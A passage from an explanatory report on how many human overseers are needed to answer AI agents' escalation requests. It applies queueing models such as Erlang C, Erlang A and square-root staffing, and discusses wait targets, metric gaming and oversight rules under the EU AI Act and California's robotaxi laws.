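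*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models agents of this kind in a simulation of software development. In each sprint, or planning period, the number of new escalations follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is proportional to the work that agents have completed. The mean also rises as the code accumulates technical debt, meaning shortcuts that someone will have to fix later. Any escalations that people don't resolve carry over to the next sprint:

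backlog = previous backlog + new escalations − resolved escalations, but never less than zero

The formula for new escalations does not include the backlog, so a long queue does not by itself make agents escalate less often. If people resolve fewer escalations than arrive, the backlog grows from one sprint to the next.

If agents start a new task whenever they have to wait, the number of unanswered questions is no longer limited to the number of agents. Erlang C is then the better model, and ten overseers with a load of 10 erlangs would again have a queue that never reaches a steady state. If one agent's sub-tasks tend to raise questions at the same time, waits will be longer than Erlang C predicts.

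## Choosing how long a request may wait

The Erlang C formula predicts how long requests will wait with any number of overseers, but a manager still has to decide which waits are acceptable. The size of the team depends heavily on how the manager expresses the target. One department of the example company, with an offered load of 10 erlangs and five-minute reviews, could need anything from 11 to 18 people:

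| Target | Fewest overseers |
|---|---|
| Mean wait under 5 minutes | 11 |
| 95% of requests opened within 5 minutes | 13 |
| 99% within 5 minutes | 14 |
| 80% within 20 seconds | 14 |
| 95% within 30 seconds | 16 |
| 99% within 30 seconds | 18 |

### What each kind of target leaves out

The simplest target is a limit on the mean wait, but very different waits can have the same mean. Four callers who wait 0, 10, 30 and 100 seconds have a mean wait of 35 seconds, and so do four callers who each wait 35 seconds.

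Call centres more often set a service level, the share of calls that staff answer within a stated time. Every call that misses the limit counts the same, however late staff answer it. If the limit is 20 seconds, the first group scores 50%. A group that waits 0, 10, 24 and 30 seconds also scores 50%, although its longest wait is less than a third as long.

A high percentile is the wait that only a small share of requests exceed. The tail formula gives the wait exceeded by a share q of requests:

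t = S/(N − R) × ln(C/q)

With twelve overseers, 5% of requests wait more than 5.5 minutes and 1% wait more than 9.5. Like a service level, a percentile doesn't show how long the requests beyond it wait. A 99% target is also less strict than it sounds, because a department that sends 120 requests an hour can meet it even if more than one request an hour waits too long.

These targets treat all requests alike, whether an agent is asking about a file name or about a large payment. A manager can instead estimate the harm that delay causes and weigh it against wages. Suppose an idle agent costs the company €0.50 a minute, an overseer costs €40 an hour, and each request that waits more than five minutes causes €50 of damage on average. The hourly cost is then

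40N + 120 × (0.50 × mean wait in minutes + 50 × P(W > 5 minutes))

This comes to €634 with thirteen overseers, €592 with fourteen and €610 with fifteen, so fourteen is the cheapest. The guess about damage can be rough, because the best number would only fall to thirteen at €5 per late request and rise to fifteen at €500.

An average can still mislead if a few requests account for most of the risk. Suppose one late request in a thousand costs €50,000 and the others cost nothing. The average is still €50, so the formula still gives fourteen overseers, but it would be better to identify the dangerous requests and move them to the front of the queue.

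### Why 80% in 20 seconds

The best-known service level is 80% of calls answered within 20 seconds, or "80/20". *Industry Average for Service Level is changing from 80% in 20 Seconds*, an article in the trade publication Call Centre Helper, reports a survey of over 600 people in the industry. Their targets clustered around 80/20, though a significant number of centres aimed higher.

Nobody seems to know where the 80/20 figures came from. Voiso, a company that sells call-centre software, looked for an original study and found only secondary sources that repeated one another, and no such study has turned up elsewhere. Voiso suggests that early makers of telephone switches shipped 80/20 as a default setting, and that contracts then adopted it because both sides could measure it. This explanation comes from a company blog and may be wrong.

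Evidence about callers gives little support for a 20-second limit. The trade publication CCW Digital reports that waits under 30 seconds generally have little effect on customers' experience, and in insurance it found no strong effect on satisfaction for waits of up to two minutes. But callers were much more sensitive to waiting in a group of centres where waits varied a lot from day to day.

A software agent doesn't get annoyed, so there is even less reason to borrow the figure. The limit should depend on what happens during the wait. An agent that can work on something else may lose nothing by waiting an hour, while a robotaxi stopped across a junction causes trouble within a minute.

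### Testing the wait against the reversibility window

*SARC* limits the wait by requiring each rule that sends a question to a person to specify a reversibility window, the time within which the action can still be undone without increasing cost. If the mean wait is longer than the window, the organisation must add overseers, change the rule, or block the action outright. If nobody decides before the window closes, the software denies the action.

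This is a better basis for a limit than a convention from telephony, but the mean wait doesn't show how many requests wait too long. With a five-minute window, twelve overseers would easily pass a test of the mean wait, yet the software would deny about 6% of requests, or 58 in an eight-hour shift, before anyone had looked at them. The true number would be slightly lower, because each denied request leaves the queue and shortens the wait for the rest. Keeping the share of requests denied this way below 1% takes fourteen overseers.

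The test also leaves out the time a review takes. *SARC* denies the action unless a decision arrives in time, so the wait and the review must both fit into the window. If review times are exponential with a mean of five minutes, 37% of requests would have no decision after five minutes even if an overseer started on each one at once. With twelve overseers, 47% would have none. The window in *SARC*'s purchase-order example is ten minutes, and the department would still have no decision on 19% of requests by then, though nearly all of those would be under review. Hiring can't reduce the 19% below 13.5%, the share of reviews that take over ten minutes. Getting below that would require quicker reviews or a longer window.

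When waits exceed the window, one remedy *SARC* recommends is a stricter trigger that escalates earlier. This could make matters worse, because *SARC* also warns that a stricter trigger produces more questions and longer waits.

Denial by default suits a purchase order, which someone can usually submit again. It is riskier when inaction is dangerous, for example when an agent asks permission to disconnect a server that an intruder is using. It also can't help when the question comes after the action, as *SARC* allows. The software then needs a default that reverses what the agent did, and must apply it before the window closes.

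### Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

*SARC* offers its test as a way to implement Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use and can override or reverse their output. It sets no maximum wait and no minimum share of requests. In the purchase-order example, the organisation chooses the €50,000 threshold and the ten minutes itself, with legal advice. *SARC* acknowledges that legal scholars dispute how to translate the article into operating rules.

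The effect of a slow queue on oversight depends on whether actions wait for approval. If the software blocks every action until someone approves it, no unapproved action would get through, even with nobody on duty. Having too few overseers would reduce the amount of work completed, and might tempt the organisation to loosen the rule. If actions go ahead by default, or have already happened when the request is sent, a late answer means no one could override the system in time. A regulator would then need to know what share of actions passed the override window without a decision, which the mean wait doesn't measure.

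Organisations still have time to collect such figures. An amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Ordinary purchasing is not a listed use, so Article 14 may not apply to *SARC*'s example.

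### California's 30-second rule

Since 1 July 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), or AB 1777, has required robotaxi companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. The rule covers a dedicated telephone line and a two-way voice device in each car. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, have it move as an official directs, or let the official move it. A company that does not certify full compliance can't renew its permit or extend it to new driving conditions.

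AB 1777 does not allow any share of calls to be answered late. Under Erlang C, no team can guarantee this, because a burst of calls can always exceed the number of people on duty. A line with the same load as the department would need 18 people to answer 99% of calls within 30 seconds and 21 to answer 99.9%. An emergency line probably carries a much smaller load, but its calls come in bunches. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

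A company can also answer in time without solving the problem. At a city hearing in March, San Francisco's deputy fire chief Patrick Rabbitt said that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to, KQED reported.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* that its own rules include the 30-second duty. There appears to be no public information on penalties for breaking it or on how quickly companies answer. The regulators' reported interventions since July concern how the cars behave. In July, federal officials told companies to stop their vehicles from blocking emergency crews, according to KFBK's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). In November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways after problems in construction zones,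 according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

Starting in July 2028, a second law, signed on 30 September 2026, will add to the rule. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), keeps the 30-second limit and requires enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. Companies must give the DMV quarterly records of how they responded to emergencies, and the DMV must publish summaries. Courts will be able to impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. This 30-minute limit is a closer measure of the actual harm than the time taken to answer a call.

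Legislators considered other kinds of target. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft describes a requirement for technicians to reach the scene within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. The draft also required one remote worker for every five vehicles, while Waymo has one for about every 43. The final law contains neither provision. A fixed ratio would have required the same number of people on duty even if the cars came to need much less help.

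### How a target changes the order of work

Caddick notes in *Is 80/20 Still a Reasonable Service Level?* that a call centre that misses its service level can face a financial penalty or lose the whole contract. Managers therefore have a reason to improve the score even in ways that make some people wait longer. Once a call has passed the time limit, answering it no longer improves the score. The mathematician Koole (2013) points out that the best strategy for the score is then to give that caller the lowest priority, or to wait for them to hang up.

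Suppose an outage leaves twelve overseers with 20 requests that have just passed a five-minute limit, while two new requests arrive each minute. Ignoring random variation, the team needs 50 minutes to clear the backlog, whichever requests it handles first. If the overseers take the oldest request first, all the requests that arrive in the next 20 minutes will be late too. If they take new requests first and handle the old ones only when no new ones are waiting, only the original 20 will be late.

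| Over the next 50 minutes | Oldest first | New requests first |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered within the limit | 60 of 120 (50%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |
| Average wait from now on | 4.2 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Longest further wait for the original 20 | 8 minutes | 50 minutes |

The second method raises a failing score above 80% without saving any waiting time, and an agent in the backlog may wait most of an hour as a result.

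Call centres can do the same with whole periods of the day. In *Service-Level Agreements in Call Centers*, Milner and Olsen (2008) studied a centre that served both contract clients and other callers. It gave contract clients' calls priority only in quiet hours, when priority mattered least. Using an approximation for busy systems, Milner and Olsen show that this is rational if the contract specifies a percentile of delay. When a contract covers only 80% of calls, the centre can let the other 20% wait at the busiest times. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Some phone agreements have a catch* (2005), Olsen said contract clients could even get worse service than without a contract. A department that shares overseers with others could be treated the same way if its agreement specified only a monthly percentage.

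Contracts can prevent this by measuring shorter periods. Baron and Milner (2009), in *Staffing to Maximize Profit for Call Centers with Alternate Service-Level Agreements*, analyse agreements that measure performance over a period such as a rush hour, so good service at night can't make up for poor service at noon. But short periods produce noisy scores. *Service-Level Variability of Inbound Call Centers* reports that the service level varies widely even over a day, so planning for its expected value is not enough. On average, fourteen overseers would open 87% of the department's requests within 20 seconds. Even if every wait were independent, the figure for a single hour could easily be six percentage points higher or lower. The real spread is wider, because requests that arrive close together share the same queue.

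The choice of which requests to count also matters. Gans and colleagues note that a call centre's "average speed of answer" leaves out callers who hang up, so managers also need the abandonment rate. The omission can be more serious with AI agents. If software withdraws every unanswered request after five minutes, a five-minute service level based only on answered requests would be 100%, even with one overseer where twelve were needed. According to Voiso, US Medicare rules address this problem for insurers' call centres by setting a target of answering 80% of calls within 30 seconds and also capping abandoned calls at 5%.

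### England's four-hour target

The best-studied waiting target is the one for hospital emergency departments in England. From 2004 they were expected to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours, and the government lowered the share to 95% in 2010. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, collects evidence of gaming. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of treating them within four hours, because the clock started only when patients entered.

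The target nevertheless seems to have saved lives. Many patients left just before the four-hour mark. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used this spike to estimate the distribution of times without the target, then compared it with the actual one. The target shortened affected patients' stays in the department by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, which raised costs. After comparing patients by severity and hospitals by crowding, the researchers concluded that shorter waits were the most likely reason for the lower mortality.

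Some hospitals manipulated the figures, but the target still sped up treatment for many patients, so evidence of gaming alone does not show that a target does more harm than good. However, the benefit came where delay was dangerous and doctors could respond by ordering more tests. An overseer close to a deadline may have no equivalent option and could approve the action without reading the details. A spike in logged answers just before the limit would be a reason to check those decisions.

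### Measures that are harder to game

A better measure would include how long each request waits past the limit. *A discussion of service level metrics* (2010), a post on a blog about call-centre mathematics, proposes the average excess, which is the time each call waits beyond the limit, averaged over all calls. With a 20-second limit, waits of 0, 10, 30 and 100 seconds exceed it by 0, 0, 10 and 80 seconds, so the average excess is 22.5 seconds. Waits of 0, 10, 24 and 30 seconds have an average excess of only 3.5 seconds, although both groups have a service level of 50%. Koole recommends the same measure because it removes the reward for neglecting callers who have already waited past the limit.

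In the backlog example, the average excess is 1.25 minutes if overseers take the oldest requests first and 4.2 minutes if they take new ones first. The ranking is the reverse of the one the service level gives. A manager can also use the measure to plan staffing, since under Erlang C

average excess = P(W > t) × S/(N − R)

With a five-minute limit this is 75 seconds for eleven overseers, 9 seconds for twelve and 1.4 seconds for thirteen.

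Milner and Olsen favour adding to contracts a term based on the square of the delay. An hour's wait then counts 36 times as much as a ten-minute wait, so leaving a few requests until last carries a heavy penalty. Both measures count each extra minute at least as much as the one before. Under any such measure, serving the oldest request first gives the best score if the requests are otherwise alike.

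A single very long wait can still go unnoticed in an average. If one request in 120 waits two hours, it adds less than a minute to the average excess. Some call centres therefore also report the longest wait in each half-hour, as Gans and colleagues mention.

Timeouts need a separate count. If the software withdraws requests when they reach the limit, the average excess over the limit is zero no matter how many agents go unanswered. The clock should start when the agent first needs an answer and keep running if the agent has to ask again. Otherwise, part of the wait would go unmeasured when software holds requests back before they enter the queue, as it did when ambulances waited outside English hospitals.

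Every waiting-time measure improves when overseers decide without reading, so someone also has to check a sample of their answers. Hossain and colleagues tested prompts of different lengths, and people answered the shortest one fastest. A manager who looked only at waiting times would choose that prompt, but choosing well requires knowing how many harmful actions people approved with each prompt.

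## Square-root staffing: a quick rule for the number of overseers

A manager with a target can find the right team by trying different values of N in the Erlang C formula, but has to repeat the search whenever the load changes. The square-root rule gives nearly the same answer on a pocket calculator, and it shows how the team should grow with the load:

N = R + β√R

The second term is the safety staffing, the number of overseers on duty beyond the offered load R. The manager sets it by choosing β, the service grade. A higher β means fewer waits and more idle overseers.

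A department with a load of 10 erlangs and 13 overseers has a β of 3/√10, or 0.95. At the same service grade, a load of 40 erlangs needs 0.95 × √40 = 6 people beyond the load, or 46 overseers. Quadrupling the load therefore only doubles the safety staffing, from 3 to 6.

### Where the square root comes from

Suppose the department had unlimited overseers, so that every request went straight to a person. If each review took exactly five minutes, the number of busy overseers at any moment would equal the number of requests that arrived in the previous five minutes. With Poisson arrivals, this number follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. When review times vary, the number of busy overseers still follows a Poisson distribution with mean R.

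Unless R is very small, this distribution is close to a normal distribution (a bell curve). The number of busy overseers typically differs from its mean by about 32% at a load of 10, but by only about 16% at a load of 40, so a larger team needs proportionally fewer spare people.

A real team runs short when an unlimited team would have N or more people busy. The bell curve puts the chance of this at

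1 − Φ(β)

where Φ(β) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below β. For β = 0.95 this gives 17%, but the Erlang C formula gives 29% for thirteen overseers. The estimate is too low because an unlimited team never has a backlog. In a real team, requests pile up while everyone is busy, and the overseers then have to work through them when they would otherwise have been free. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) therefore recommends keeping the form of the rule and increasing the multiplier.

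### Halfin and Whitt's formula

Halfin and Whitt (1981), in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers*, found how large the multiplier has to be. Mathematicians already had two ways to approximate a large or busy queue. One kept the number of servers fixed while utilisation approached 100%, and in that limit almost every customer waits. The other added servers and customers at a fixed utilisation below 100%, and in that limit almost nobody waits. In most real queues some customers wait and others don't, so Halfin and Whitt let the load and the number of servers grow together while holding the delay probability constant. This works only if the safety staffing grows in proportion to √R. The delay probability then approaches

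C ≈ 1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

where φ(β) = e^(−β²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at β. In Excel, NORM.S.DIST(β, TRUE) gives Φ and NORM.S.DIST(β, FALSE) gives φ.

*Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) gives a short proof that starts from Erlang B, the share of requests that N overseers would turn away if there were no queue. B is the probability that a Poisson number with mean R equals N, divided by the probability that it is at most N. For large R, the first probability is close to φ(β)/√R and the second to Φ(β). Erlang C can be written as B/(1 − (R/N)(1 − B)), and for large R the denominator is close to β/√R + B. Every term contains 1/√R, which cancels and leaves Halfin and Whitt's formula, so the delay probability in a large team depends only on β.

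For β = 0.95, Φ is 0.829 and φ is 0.254, so the formula gives 24%.

| | Unlimited-overseer estimate | Halfin–Whitt formula | Exact Erlang C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 10, N = 13 | 17% | 24% | 29% |
| R = 40, N = 46 | 17% | 24% | 27% |

The Halfin–Whitt limit always slightly understates the delay probability. *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula* (D'Auria, 2011) proves a conjecture about how Erlang C behaves under square-root staffing, and the result implies that the exact probability is never below the limit. The gap shrinks as teams grow. With β = 1, the limit is 22.3%, and the exact probability is 27.0% for ten overseers, 24.4% for fifty and 22.8% for a thousand.

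Because the error always has the same sign, a manager can correct for it. Janssen, van Leeuwaarden and Zwart, in *Refining square root staffing by expanding Erlang C*, derived the number of people to add. If ε is the share of requests allowed to wait, and β is the service grade at which the Halfin–Whitt formula equals ε, their correction simplifies to

extra overseers = β²(3 + β² − ε) / (6(1 − ε + β²))

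It matters only for strict targets. The table shows the results for a load of 10 erlangs, rounded up to whole people:

| Share allowed to wait | β | Square-root rule | With correction | Exact Erlang C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 3.12 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.001% | 4.28 | 24 | 27 | 27 |

For the 10% target, the uncorrected rule gives fifteen overseers and barely misses, with 10.2% of requests waiting. For the 0.1% target, it gives twenty overseers, and almost four times as many requests would wait as intended.

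### Three ways for a team to grow

As the number of agents increases, a manager could keep the ratio N/R constant, keep the same number of spare people, or keep the same β. *Economies of Scale*, a one-page table, compares the three. Starting from thirteen overseers, a load of 10 and five-minute reviews, they lead to very different teams:

| Kept constant | Load (R) | Overseers | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
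|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting team | 10 | 13 | 77% | 29% | 29 seconds |
| N/R | 40 | 52 | 77% | 5% | 1 second |
| N/R | 1,000 | 1,300 | 77% | almost none | almost zero |
| N − R | 40 | 43 | 93% | 54% | 54 seconds |
| N − R | 1,000 | 1,003 | 99.7% | 89% | 89 seconds |
| β | 40 | 46 | 87% | 27% | 13 seconds |
| β | 1,000 | 1,030 | 97% | 25% | 2.5 seconds |

Queueing theorists call staffing quality-driven when N/R stays constant as the load grows. Waits disappear, but almost a quarter of the staff's time remains idle however large the team becomes. At a load of 1,000, the company pays 270 more people than it would at a constant β.

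Keeping N − R constant as the team grows is called efficiency-driven staffing. In a large team, overseers are almost never idle and almost every request waits. The waits stay moderate, because delayed requests wait S/(N − R), or 100 seconds, on average at any team size. But the team has almost no room for error. With 1,003 overseers, a 0.3% rise in requests would bring the load up to the size of the team, and the queue would never settle to a stable length. Whitt (2004), in *Efficiency-Driven Heavy-Traffic Approximations for Many-Server Queues with Abandonments*, gives the same warning about large teams that run this close to full load, unless customers give up waiting.

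With a constant β, utilisation approaches 100% while the share of requests that wait settles near 24%. The mean wait shrinks in proportion to 1/√R. This balanced case is known as the quality-and-efficiency-driven (QED) regime. *Some Asymptotic Properties of the Erlang-C Formula in Many-Server Limiting Regimes* (Gopalakrishnan and Zhong, 2023) proves that this regime is the dividing line. The delay probability tends to zero if safety staffing grows faster than √R and to one if it grows more slowly.

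A fixed number of vehicles per overseer is a quality-driven rule if each vehicle continues to request help at the same rate. Waymo's present ratio of 70 overseers to 3,000 vehicles would put 467 people on duty for a fleet of 20,000. If those 70 overseers worked as a single team with a load of 60 erlangs, their β would be 1.29. A fleet of 20,000 would raise the load to 400 erlangs, and keeping β at 1.29 would require 426 overseers, with the same delay probability as before and shorter waits.

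### Choosing β from costs

Instead of picking a delay probability, a manager can choose β by comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of staff. Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman worked out how in *Dimensioning large call centers* (2004). Let a be the hourly cost of an overseer, w the hourly cost of one waiting agent, and r the ratio w/a. The total hourly cost is aN plus w times the average number of agents waiting. Under square-root staffing that average is about √R × C/β, so

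hourly cost ≈ aR + a√R × (β + rC/β)

The company has to pay the first part, aR, whatever β it chooses. In the second part, raising β adds staff but shortens the queue. Neither R nor the review time appears inside the brackets, so the best β depends only on r and stays the same as the team grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cost ratio at which any given β is best:

r = β² / (C(2 + β² − C))

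A spreadsheet can list r for many values of β, and the manager reads off the nearest. The table shows the results for a load of 10, before rounding, next to the number that Erlang C shows to be cheapest:

| Cost ratio (r) | Best β | Square-root rule | Cheapest by Erlang C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 11.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 12.7 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 15.3 | 16 |
| 100 | 2.47 | 17.8 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.17 | 20.0 | 21 |

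Janssen and colleagues report that the rule usually came within one person of the optimum in numerical experiments by Borst and colleagues. Janssen's group found larger shortfalls when waiting is extremely expensive. When the ratio of waiting cost to staffing cost is 100,000 and the load is 10, the rule gives 23.6 overseers, while the best number is 26.2.

In the first worked case, the department's agents tidy up old records, and nobody needs the results before the next day. The manager puts the cost of a waiting agent at €4 an hour and pays overseers €40 an hour, so r is 0.1 and the rule gives 11 overseers. The mean wait is then 3.4 minutes, and waiting costs €27 an hour in total. A twelfth overseer would reduce that by €18 an hour but cost €40 an hour.

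A small error in the load estimate can erase this saving. If the true load were 10.5 instead of 10, eleven overseers would cost about €510 an hour, including the cost of waiting, and twelve would cost €496. A manager who isn't sure of the load to within 5% should probably hire the twelfth person even in this case.

In the second case, delay risks harm. The agents watch a company's network and ask permission to disconnect computers that an intruder may be using. The manager estimates that each hour of waiting causes €4,000 of damage on average, or about €67 a minute. This makes r 100, so the rule gives 18 overseers. Only 1.6% of requests wait, while the overseers are idle 44% of the time. Under Erlang C, 19 would be slightly cheaper, at €795 an hour instead of €800.

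Nobody can estimate such damage precisely, so it is safer to overestimate it than to underestimate it. A manager who guessed ten times too high would use the rule to choose 20 overseers, at a true cost of €815 an hour. One who guessed ten times too low would choose 15, at a true cost of €1,416 an hour, because an average of 0.2 agents would be waiting at €4,000 an hour each.

A manager can also work backwards from the size of a team to the waiting cost it implies. For a department with thirteen overseers and a β of 0.95, that staffing level is best when r is about 1.4. If an overseer costs €40 an hour, this means that a waiting agent costs €55 an hour. Under Erlang C, thirteen overseers are cheapest for any waiting cost between €31 and €78 an hour. If the manager believes that waiting costs much more than that, the team is too small.

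This method assumes that every minute of waiting does the same harm, so it doesn't suit tasks where the damage comes all at once when a deadline passes. It also assumes that whoever pays the overseers is harmed by delays. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues model a free online service that is funded by advertising and whose users join as long as the benefit outweighs the delay. When users decide individually, the company makes the most profit with only two spare servers, however large the service becomes. An AI vendor that supplied the overseers while its customers bore the delays could have a similar reason to understaff.

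### Where the rule fails

The rule is least accurate for very small teams. When Ana and Ben share a load of one erlang, β is 1 and the Halfin–Whitt formula gives 22% as the share of requests that wait, but the exact figure is 33%. Rounding to a whole number of overseers matters even more, because adding a third person would cut the exact figure to 9%. Below about ten overseers, it is better to use Erlang C directly.

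The square-root rule controls the share of requests that wait, but the length of the wait grows with the review time. With a load of 10 and thirteen overseers, the mean wait is 29 seconds for five-minute reviews and 11 minutes for two-hour ones. Long reviews also make the load lag behind the arrivals. If two-hour requests begin to arrive at 9:00 at five an hour, the load is 3.9 erlangs at 10:00 and still only 8.6 at 13:00. The load persists after the last request of the day arrives, so a manager who looks only at the current arrival rate will send people home too early.

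Square-root scaling doesn't require exponential review times. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues cite proofs that utilisation, the delay probability and the mean wait scale the same way for most other distributions, as long as extremely long reviews are rare enough. However, the exact delay probability for a given β depends on the distribution.

N must also include only overseers who are available. *Queues with Rechargeable Servers* (2026) models servers who sometimes need a rest after a job. The average number away equals the request rate times the chance that a review leads to a break times the break's mean length. If one review in ten leads to a ten-minute break, a department with two requests a minute has an average of 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2 people away, and needs 15 on the rota to keep 13 available. The number away also varies, so the safety staffing has to be slightly larger than the basic rule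 gives.

Another assumption is that any number of agents can run at once. If computing power or licences limit that number, some tasks have to wait for an agent before they can raise any questions. Hospitals have the same problem with nurses and beds. *The restricted Erlang-R Queue* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the square-root rule to both, for wards where patients alternate between needing a nurse and resting. It sets the number of nurses at R + β√R and the number of beds at M + γ√M, where M is the average number of beds that would be occupied if nobody had to wait, and γ does for beds what β does for nurses. If tasks would keep 120 agents occupied on average, a γ of 1 would mean allowing 131 to run at once. The number of overseers and the limit on agents have to be chosen together, because too low a limit leaves overseers idle, and too few overseers means each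 task occupies an agent for longer.

The square-root rule relies on Poisson arrivals. If requests come in bursts, their number varies by far more than √R, and the usual safety staffing is too small. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* handles such demand by replacing √R with a higher power of the load R.

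## Requests that time out or are sent again

Erlang C and the square-root rule assume that every request stays in the queue until an overseer takes it. But callers hang up, and software waiting for a person often has a time limit. If nobody answers in time, the software may deny the action, go ahead without an answer, send the request again or pass it to someone else. Timeouts shorten the queue, so Erlang C overstates the waits, but they also leave some requests unanswered.

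### The Erlang A model

In the 1940s the Swedish engineer Conny Palm extended Erlang C to include callers who hang up. Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman (2002), in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers*, named his model Erlang A, where the A stands for abandonment. Its formal name is M/M/N+M. The last M means that each request's patience, the longest it will wait before timing out, is drawn from an exponential distribution.

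Let θ be the rate at which a waiting request times out, so that mean patience is 1/θ. Setting rises in the number of requests equal to falls, as for Erlang C, gives

p(n + 1) = p(n) × R/(n + 1), when n is less than N

p(n + 1) = p(n) × λ / (N/S + (n + 1 − N)θ), when n is N or more

The second line adds the timeout rate to the overseers' combined rate of N/S, because each of the n + 1 − N waiting requests times out at rate θ. A longer queue loses requests faster, so the queue always reaches a steady state, even with fewer overseers than the load requires. A spreadsheet can calculate the probabilities as in the machine-repair model, stopping once the terms become negligible. The delay probability is the sum of p(n) for n ≥ N.

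The share of requests that time out follows from the mean wait:

share timing out = θ × mean wait

Requests time out at a rate of θ times the average queue length. By Little's law, the average queue length is λ times the mean wait, so the share of requests that time out is θ times the mean wait.

The arithmetic is easiest when mean patience equals mean review time. Every request then leaves at the same rate whether waiting or under review, and the second line becomes R/(n + 1), like the first. The number of requests in the system therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, as it would with unlimited overseers. In Excel, 1 − POISSON.DIST(N−1, R, TRUE) gives the delay probability.

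For a department with a load of 10 and twelve overseers, this comes to 30%. An average of 0.53 requests are waiting at any moment. With a mean patience of five minutes, 0.106 requests time out per minute, which is 5.3% of the two that arrive each minute.

| Overseers | Requests that wait, Erlang C | Requests that wait, Erlang A | Mean wait, Erlang C | Mean wait, Erlang A | Requests that time out |
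|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no steady state | 54% | no steady state | 38 seconds | 12.5% |
| 11 | 68% | 42% | 3.4 minutes | 25 seconds | 8.3% |
| 12 | 45% | 30% | 67 seconds | 16 seconds | 5.3% |
| 13 | 29% | 21% | 29 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.2% |
| 14 | 17% | 14% | 13 seconds | 6 seconds | 1.9% |

### Why a few timeouts shorten the queue so much

With twelve overseers, losing 5.3% of requests to timeouts cuts the mean wait from 67 seconds to 16. Reducing arrivals by 5.3% evenly across the day would cut it only to 41 seconds. A request that finds a free overseer never times out, so all the losses occur when the queue is long, and each one shortens the wait for the requests behind it.

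Mandelbaum and Zeltyn's *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (2005) gives a similar example for a team of 50 that receives 48 one-minute calls a minute. The mean wait is 20.8 seconds if no callers hang up and 3.7 seconds if 3.1% do. If the team instead received 3.1% fewer calls and no one hung up, the mean wait would be 8.8 seconds.

This is partly good news for a call centre, where a customer who hangs up may have lost only some time, but not when the request is a safety question. With twelve overseers, about six questions an hour would go unanswered, all of them at the busiest moments, when something may have gone wrong with many agents at once. Anyone who looked only at the short mean wait would miss this.

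### Formulas for larger teams

Garnett and colleagues extended Halfin and Whitt's formula to requests that time out. Let r be the square root of mean patience divided by mean review time, and let h(x) = φ(x)/(1 − Φ(x)), where φ and Φ are the normal functions from the square-root rule. Then

delay probability ≈ 1 / (1 + h(rβ)/(r h(−β)))

share timing out ≈ delay probability × (h(rβ) − rβ)/(r√N)

When r is 1, the first formula reduces to 1 − Φ(β), the estimate for unlimited overseers that was too low for Erlang C. For twelve overseers and a load of 10, the formulas give 26% of requests waiting and 4.6% timing out, while the exact values are 30% and 5.3%. Garnett and colleagues consider the formulas safe for teams with as few as 20 or 30 busy people.

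With timeouts, β can be zero or negative. If mean patience equals mean review time, a large team with no safety staffing (β = 0) answers half its requests immediately. Under Erlang C, the same result would take a β of 0.51. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn suggest that this is why some call centres do fairly well even though their managers set N equal to R.

As such a team grows, the share of requests that time out shrinks but the number rises. With ten overseers and a load of 10, the department loses 12.5% of its requests, or 15 an hour. With a thousand overseers and a load of 1,000, it would lose about 1.3%, or 150 an hour.

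When N is below R, the team can complete at most N/R of the requests, so at least 1 − N/R must time out, however long the agents are willing to wait. Eight overseers with a load of 10 would lose at least 20% of requests.

### When every request has the same time limit

Human patience varies, but developers usually set a fixed limit on how long software waits. *Call centers with impatient customers* (Zeltyn, 2004) proves that, of all distributions of patience with the same mean, a fixed limit causes the fewest timeouts and the longest average wait. With a fixed limit of five minutes, no request times out before then. If patience is exponentially distributed with the same mean, 18% of requests have a limit of less than a minute.

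His formulas for a fixed limit simplify when N is greater than R. If T is the probability under Erlang C of waiting longer than the limit, and ρ is R/N, then

share timing out = (1 − ρ)T / (1 − ρT)

With twelve overseers and a five-minute limit, T is 6.1% and ρ is 0.833, so 1.1% of requests time out. The table compares this with exponential patience that also averages five minutes:

| Overseers | Time out, exponential patience | Time out, fixed limit | Mean wait, exponential patience | Mean wait, fixed limit |
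|---|---|---|---|---|
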